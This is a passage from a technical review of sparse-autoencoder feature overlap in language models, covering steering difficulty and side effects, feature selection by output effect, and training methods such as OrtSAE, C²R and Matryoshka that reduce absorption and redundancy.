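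One of the paper's results fits this explanation. For the 9B model at layer 20, the paper measures how closely each feature's 50 nearest neighbours align with a refusal direction. Greater alignment was associated with lower steering difficulty, with a correlation of −0.450. The neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer.

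However, the "refusal direction" in this test was the average of the selected features' decoder directions, and an average lies closer to directions that are crowded together. Suppose 20 of 75 selected features form a group with cosine 0.5 between every pair, and all other pairs are at right angles. Each feature in the group then has a cosine of 0.65 with the average, while each of the others has 0.06. These values would be the same even if the group concerned an unrelated topic, such as the weather. The result therefore cannot separate the effect of crowding from that of topic, because the measure of topic itself depends on crowding.

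A better test would estimate the refusal direction from separate data and compare features that align with it equally well but differ in neighbour density. It would also steer for another behaviour, since Khan and colleagues tested only refusal. If topic explains the result, features with many close neighbours on an unrelated subject should have no advantage.

Another possibility is that later layers respond more strongly to some regions of the space and autoencoders also place more features there. Lim and colleagues' finding that crowded features in Pythia-70m are strong and matter more to the reconstruction would fit this. It is less likely that the more damaging Gemma features had stayed near their random starting points, since few if any of the selected features can have had a density near chance.

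The study also lacks a control for the length of the steering vector. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as controls, as well as the direction of a randomly chosen feature. For refusal, such a control would show how often an arbitrary vector of that length produces a 10-point rise.

Overlap directly affects the result when a researcher steers several features at once. Adding ten orthogonal directions of length one gives a vector of length 3.2. If every pair has cosine 0.5, the length is 7.4, so the same coefficient makes a change more than twice as large. A fair comparison between groups of features has to account for this difference in length.

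### The reversal on Qwen3 8B

On Qwen3 8B, crowded features were harder to steer. The correlation between density and steering difficulty was +0.275 across all 113 features, but it came entirely from the 15 that never reached the threshold, which tended to be more crowded. Among the other 98, density had no relationship with difficulty. Someone who used the Gemma results to choose features in Qwen would have favoured the ones least likely to reach the threshold.

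The researchers attribute the difference to the Qwen dictionary's BatchTopK training and to the removal of very large activations from its training data. BatchTopK alone cannot explain the difference, because the Llama dictionary used it too and its correlations had the same sign as Gemma's. The topic explanation allows for such a reversal, because a dictionary's crowded region need not be the one concerned with refusal. No one has tested whether this is true of the Qwen dictionary.

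### Side effects

A feature that is easy to steer is of little use if steering it also disturbs unrelated behaviour. Khan and colleagues left these side effects to future work. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured them for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction once, at the last token of ordinary Wikipedia passages, with a coefficient of 1. The outcomes included consistency, which is how closely the changes in the output agreed across passages, and spread, which is the number of features in a later layer's dictionary whose activation changed noticeably.

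In GPT-2, crowded features had a wider spread (rank correlation 0.466). In Pythia-70M, their effects were less consistent (−0.360), but density did not predict the spread. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictors were other properties, such as the length of the encoder row or the size of the change the direction would make if it reached the output unaltered.

Effect size may explain part of the GPT-2 result. With a fixed coefficient, a feature that moves the output more will probably also change more features in later layers. The number of changed features also depends on the later layer's dictionary. If that dictionary has split colour into ten similar features, a push towards colour may register as ten changes instead of one, even though the change in the network is the same.

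Duan also tested how well different groups of measures predicted these outcomes for features left out of the fitting. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual values, so a higher number means a better prediction, whether the outcome rises or falls with the measures.

| Outcome | Model | Density | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | GPT-2 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Consistency | Pythia-70M | 0.35 | 0.16 |
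| Consistency | Gemma 2 2B | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Spread | GPT-2 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Spread | Pythia-70M | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Spread | Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Density was the better predictor of spread in five of the six cases. Co-activation, measured here on 2,048 passages instead of 99 prompts, also had some predictive value, and in Pythia-70M it predicted spread when density could not.

Duan ranked new features by how cleanly they should steer and then steered them on new text. In GPT-2, with a ranking based only on decoder and encoder geometry, the features ranked as clean steered more consistently than those ranked as messy (0.610 against 0.538) and changed fewer later features for the same effect on the output (3.49 against 4.01). The second difference was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. With a ranking based on a broader set of measures, the clean features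 in Pythia-70M steered more consistently but did not change fewer later features. The reverse was true in Llama and, to a slight degree, in Gemma. A rule learned on one model may therefore fail on another, as it did for steering cost.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A researcher can measure a feature's effect directly instead of inferring it from the feature's neighbours. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, start with the 20 words that a feature's decoder direction promotes most strongly. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked word on the list becomes.

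Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In the Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. One feature at layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Steering strongly along its direction made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a layer 22 feature that has an output score of 0.81 led the model to write coherent sentences about hair.

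Discarding features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The average number of listed words in the generated text rose by about 0.4, from a starting level between 0.5 and 0.6. The score and this test of success use the same word list, so they are bound to agree to some extent.

AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text on a scale from 0 to 2, provides a more independent test. The AxBench paper reported a score of 0.191 for autoencoder features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues reached 0.546 using only features with an output score of at least 0.1, and on this basis claim a two- to threefold improvement. But they scored 0.293 without selection, so selection accounts for less than a doubling. At layer 31, it raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers. The selected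 average also presumably leaves out concepts whose features fell below the threshold, which someone who needs one of those concepts can't do.

Wang and colleagues propose a selection rule that needs no word list. They amplify a feature, measure the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next words, and favour the features that change it most in either direction. The table shows average AxBench scores for their 90 autoencoders.

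| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in log-probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average gain of 53% over the output score, although the averages in the table imply about 30%. They also report that the weak link between good labels and good steering disappears after selection, with a rank correlation of −0.07. But this correlation compares label scores with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the final steering score. An autoencoder that steered badly at first has more room to improve, so the result does not show that labels are irrelevant among the selected features.

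Both rules measure what the network does with a direction, so a feature's score does not depend on its neighbours in the dictionary. Near-duplicates should therefore score about equally, and a list of the highest-scoring features may contain several versions of one direction. Khan and colleagues applied a filter of this kind before measuring density, so their correlations concern differences among features already known to affect the output. No one has shown that density can be used to find such features.

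## Whether training can remove the overlap without loss

Choosing features by their effect leaves the dictionary crowded, but researchers can also change the training to reduce crowding, then check what gets worse. If crowding is a defect, removing it should make nothing worse. If crowded features represent real distinctions, removing them should raise the reconstruction error or leave some concepts without a feature. If they jointly represent one multidimensional concept, training can replace them with a different description of it. For example, the four directions described earlier can replace the many features that tile a circle, but most points then need two active features instead of one.

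Separating colour from hue also takes an extra active feature per token. Most comparisons below therefore fix the number of active features, so using more for one concept leaves fewer for the rest.

### Penalizing close directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on cosine similarity to the BatchTopK loss:

penalty = γ × mean over i of (max dᵢ·dⱼ)², over j ≠ i in the same block

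Each training step divides the 65,536 features at random into eight blocks and finds each feature's nearest neighbour within its block, which avoids comparing every pair. Any two features share a block about once in eight steps, or roughly 30,000 times over training. The penalty squares the cosine, so a nearest neighbour at cosine 0.7 adds 49 times as much as one at 0.1.

In one example, a BatchTopK feature fires only on the word "Queen". Its decoder direction is close to a sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty in general. The penalty has separated a specific concept from a general one, as expected on the defect view.

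### Weighting the penalty by activation

C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, also takes into account how strongly the features fire:

penalty = λ × mean over i of cᵢ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here j is the nearest neighbour of feature i, and cᵢ is their cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. Zᵢ is the list of feature i's activations across a batch, and its length ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

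Suppose a batch has 100 inputs with only a general concept and 10 with both the general concept and a specific one. Each concept has strength 1 when present, and the two concepts' directions are at right angles.

| Dictionary | L1 penalty | Sum of lengths | Cosine | c² × sum of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 120 | 13.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete absorption | 114.1 | 14.47 | 0.71 | 7.24 |

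L1 favours absorption because it adds up activations one input at a time. The sum of lengths favours separate features but still allows partial absorption. If A is the general concept's energy where it occurs alone and B is the specific concept's energy, the sum is lowest when the specific feature absorbs a share 1/(1 + √(A/B)) of the general concept. This share is 24% in this example and about 10% at the median ratio of 82 that Jin and colleagues measured. The cosine factor removes this incentive because the whole penalty is zero when the directions are at right angles.

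The penalty is weaker for features that fire rarely or faintly, which gives new features time to develop but could leave overlap among rare ones. To check for this, Jin and colleagues compared absorption for common and rare first letters. But they used an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, so the result does not show how C²R treats rare features.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do not penalize cosine at all. They require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest:

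loss = sum of ‖x − x̂ₛ‖², over s = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

where x̂ₛ is the reconstruction from the first s features. Suppose the first 2,048 include a colour feature but no red one. If the colour feature fires on a red token, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1. If a later feature has absorbed colour and the colour feature stays silent, that error rises to 2, and the later feature cannot reduce it.

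With 40 active features per token at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Each first letter took one feature on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. In a model trained on children's stories, a feature for female words still fired on "Lily", although the dictionary also had a feature for that name. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, the feature for female words no longer fired on "Lily".

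Training with nested dictionaries reduced variance explained from 72% to 70% and took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues also found a trade-off between reconstruction and absorption when they varied the number of dictionaries. Using three instead of five preserved the model's predictions better but increased absorption, while using ten reduced absorption slightly but did much more harm to the predictions.

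### The methods side by side

Jin and colleagues trained all of these designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and 100 active per token. The output score is 1 if replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much as setting the activation to zero does.

The last two columns report ablation tests, the closest available substitute for steering scores. SCR (spurious correlation removal) trains a classifier on biased data, such as a dataset in which all the nurses are women, and measures how far ablating the gender features corrects the classifier. TPP (targeted probe perturbation) measures whether ablating one class's features harms only the classifier for that class. The first four columns are averages over five training runs.

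| Method | Output score | Label score | Maximum cosine | Absorption | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.931 | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.930 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 0.931 | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.931 | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.037 |

All three alternatives had less absorption than BatchTopK and did better on both ablation tests, with equally good labels. Matryoshka was best on absorption and ablation but had the lowest output score. The absorption intervals for OrtSAE and C²R overlap, so their order is uncertain. Jin and colleagues also report that C²R had the lowest absorption in two 8-billion-parameter models, but their figures show this only for Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, absorption was 0.035 for Matryoshka and 0.041 for C²R.

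The loss is clearer in variance explained, which Korznikov and colleagues measured in layer 20 autoencoders with 70 active features. In Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK explained 84.3% of the variance, OrtSAE 83.6% and Matryoshka 81.1%. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 76.9%, 76.2% and 72.2%. OrtSAE therefore left 3% to 4% more variance unexplained than BatchTopK did, and Matryoshka left about 20% more.

The most direct evidence on how removing overlap affects performance comes from varying λ, the strength of C²R. As λ rose from 0.1 to 5, the average maximum cosine fell from 0.29 to 0.10 and absorption fell from 0.19 to 0.06, while the output score did not change. At λ = 10, the cosine fell to 0.08 and the output score dropped from 0.963 to 0.952. Random directions in a dictionary of this shape would have a maximum cosine of about 0.09, so training could remove nearly all the overlap above chance before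 the model's predictions got worse. This strongly supports the view that reconstruction does not depend on the overlap.

Steady average scores are weak evidence that no concept was lost. If a thousand concepts that each occur once in a million tokens lost their features, 0.1% of tokens would be affected, and the average scores would hardly move. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. They also found that 4.6% of OrtSAE's features were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK and 0.9% for C²R. A better test of the resolution view would count how many rare concepts keep a feature, as Templeton and colleagues did for chemical elements and London boroughs.

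Researchers can also test autoencoders on models trained on chess and Othello, where they know which properties of the board the features should represent. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but they recovered these properties only about as well as other designs, and slightly less well when more than 150 features were active.

### Why a lower cosine is not enough

A method trained to lower cosines will usually do so, whether or not its features improve. A random dictionary would have a lower maximum cosine than OrtSAE, even though its features would represent nothing. Matryoshka's drop in cosine from 0.33 to 0.19 is more informative because its loss contains no cosine term.

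The claim that OrtSAE finds new features has a similar weakness. Korznikov and colleagues call a feature unique if its cosine similarity with every feature in the other dictionary is below 0.2. By this measure, 9% of OrtSAE's features were unique compared with BatchTopK's, and 1.5% of BatchTopK's were unique compared with OrtSAE's. But a random direction would also count as unique. Dead features could make up half of the 9% if they were as common in these dictionaries as in the ones Jin and colleagues trained, and if they kept nearly random directions.

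Two variants of C²R show how far the measures can diverge. One penalises all pairs instead of only nearest neighbours, and the other leaves out the cosine factor.

| Version | Output score | Label score | Maximum cosine | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full C²R | 0.963 | 0.924 | 0.099 | 0.059 |
| All pairs | 0.944 | 0.949 | 0.566 | 0.026 |
| No cosine factor | 0.844 | 0.987 | 0.433 | 0.052 |

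Both variants had less absorption than full C²R, but their directions were much more crowded than BatchTopK's. The version that damaged the model's predictions most also had the best labels. A researcher who chose by label scores alone or absorption alone would therefore pick one of the damaged versions.

Cosine similarity also misses directions that combine several others. Korznikov et al. and Bussmann et al. therefore each train a meta-autoencoder on the decoder directions and measure how much of the variance in those directions it explains. Bussmann et al. found that it explained 55% for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka in their largest dictionaries. *MetaSAEs* trains against this measure by penalizing directions that a small second dictionary can rebuild from a few parts. The meta-autoencoder score is therefore not an independent test of that method, just as cosine similarity is not an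 independent test of OrtSAE.

### Hedging

Korznikov and colleagues point to another drawback of nesting, which Chanin and colleagues named feature hedging in 2025. If a dictionary is too narrow to give correlated concepts their own features, it mixes the concepts together, and the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka autoencoder is narrow by design.

The colour example shows how this can happen. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for only one feature for the whole family, and red and blue are equally common. A feature along colour leaves a squared error of 1 on every token, while one along colour + ½ red + ½ blue leaves an error of ½, so the mixture gives a lower loss. Later features can then remove the remaining error by adding ½(red − blue) on red tokens and ½(blue − red) on blue ones. The full dictionary reconstructs every token exactly with two active features, as it would with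 separate colour and hue features.

This dictionary would score well on the usual measures. The general feature fires on every coloured token, so there is no absorption. It is orthogonal to both corrections, which point in opposite directions, so no feature has a positive cosine with another. Yet no feature represents colour alone. Ablating the general feature on a red token leaves ½ red − ½ blue, which includes a negative amount of blue even though the token had no blue component.

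OrtSAE would not penalize the opposite directions either. But *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalizes the squared dot products of all pairs, so it penalizes opposite directions as much as parallel ones.

The amount of mixing depends on how often the concepts occur together. If a specific concept occurs in 5% of the general concept's cases, the best single direction for both includes only about 5% of the specific concept's direction. This may be why Matryoshka directions closely matched the true ones in toy data, with only slight mixing.

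### The price depends on sparsity

A dictionary gains more from merging two concepts when it may use fewer features per token. In the GPT-2 autoencoders of Gerasimov and colleagues, each extra active feature between 32 and 48 added about 0.13 percentage points of explained variance, but each one between 64 and 80 added only about 0.06. Merging colour with red frees one feature on each red token, so the gain from merging is about twice as large in the sparser range.

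If the limit on active features allows only one to fire for the colour family, separate features lose half of the squared length of colour + red, while a merged feature loses nothing. A cosine penalty then conflicts with reconstruction. With more active features, the same penalty may increase reconstruction error only slightly. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' explanation of splitting. Bussmann and colleagues also found that Matryoshka's disadvantage in preserving the model's predictions shrank as more features were active.

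Raising the limit on active features per input indefinitely does not solve the problem. Plascencia's autoencoders used far more features per input than the data contained, and still almost none of their directions matched the true ones. A cosine penalty could spread such directions apart without making them correct. "No loss" therefore means no loss at a particular sparsity, and a method that causes none at 100 active features could cause some at 20.

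### Training on the model's output

An earlier method lowered cosines indirectly. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and trained the autoencoder to keep GPT-2's predictions unchanged. This end-to-end training keeps the L1 penalty but drops the requirement to match the activation. A second version also requires later layers to keep their usual activations.

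They compared three autoencoders that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training | Active features | Live features | Rise in prediction loss | Maximum cosine, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | – |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | −0.166 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | −0.04 |

One possible explanation is that much of the crowding in the standard dictionary comes from features that record real differences between inputs that hardly affect the network's output.

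But the purely end-to-end version can preserve the network's output while changing the activations in later layers. Requiring those activations to match the originals removed about three quarters of the reduction in cosine similarity, even though the version with this requirement had the fewest live features. Some of the extra orthogonality may therefore come from directions that preserve the output but that the original network doesn't use. Braun and colleagues also report that features from purely end-to-end training were not robust across random seeds. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as with the standard method.

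### Rebuilding a dictionary from recurring features

Gerasimov and colleagues combined the results of many runs without changing the loss. They went through the features of several GPT-2 autoencoders in order, adding each to a pool only if its cosine with every feature already there was below 0.7. They then used the 16,384 pooled features that had reappeared in the most runs to initialise a new autoencoder, and tuned it on about 2 million tokens.

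The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the features that reappeared least often did worse than a randomly initialised autoencoder given the same short training. The table compares the new dictionary with an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

| Test | Ordinary | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Label score | 0.818 | 0.850 |
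| SCR | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| TPP | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The small declines in SCR and TPP suggest that some of the discarded features helped isolate concepts. During tuning, some of the chosen features changed into ones that reappear less often, so less stable directions seem to help reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues limit their conclusion to dictionaries pooled from several runs, and do not claim that a single run could be as stable without losing accuracy. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nested training does not guarantee this either.

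The pooling rule also applies to features from the same run, so the new autoencoder starts without any pair at cosine 0.7 or above. After tuning, it still reconstructs about as well as before. Pairs that close therefore seem unnecessary, unless tuning brings them back. Counting close pairs after tuning would show whether this happens. The rule does not remove looser groups. Merged red and merged blue, at cosine 0.5, would both enter the pool, and both would probably be chosen because they should reappear in every run.
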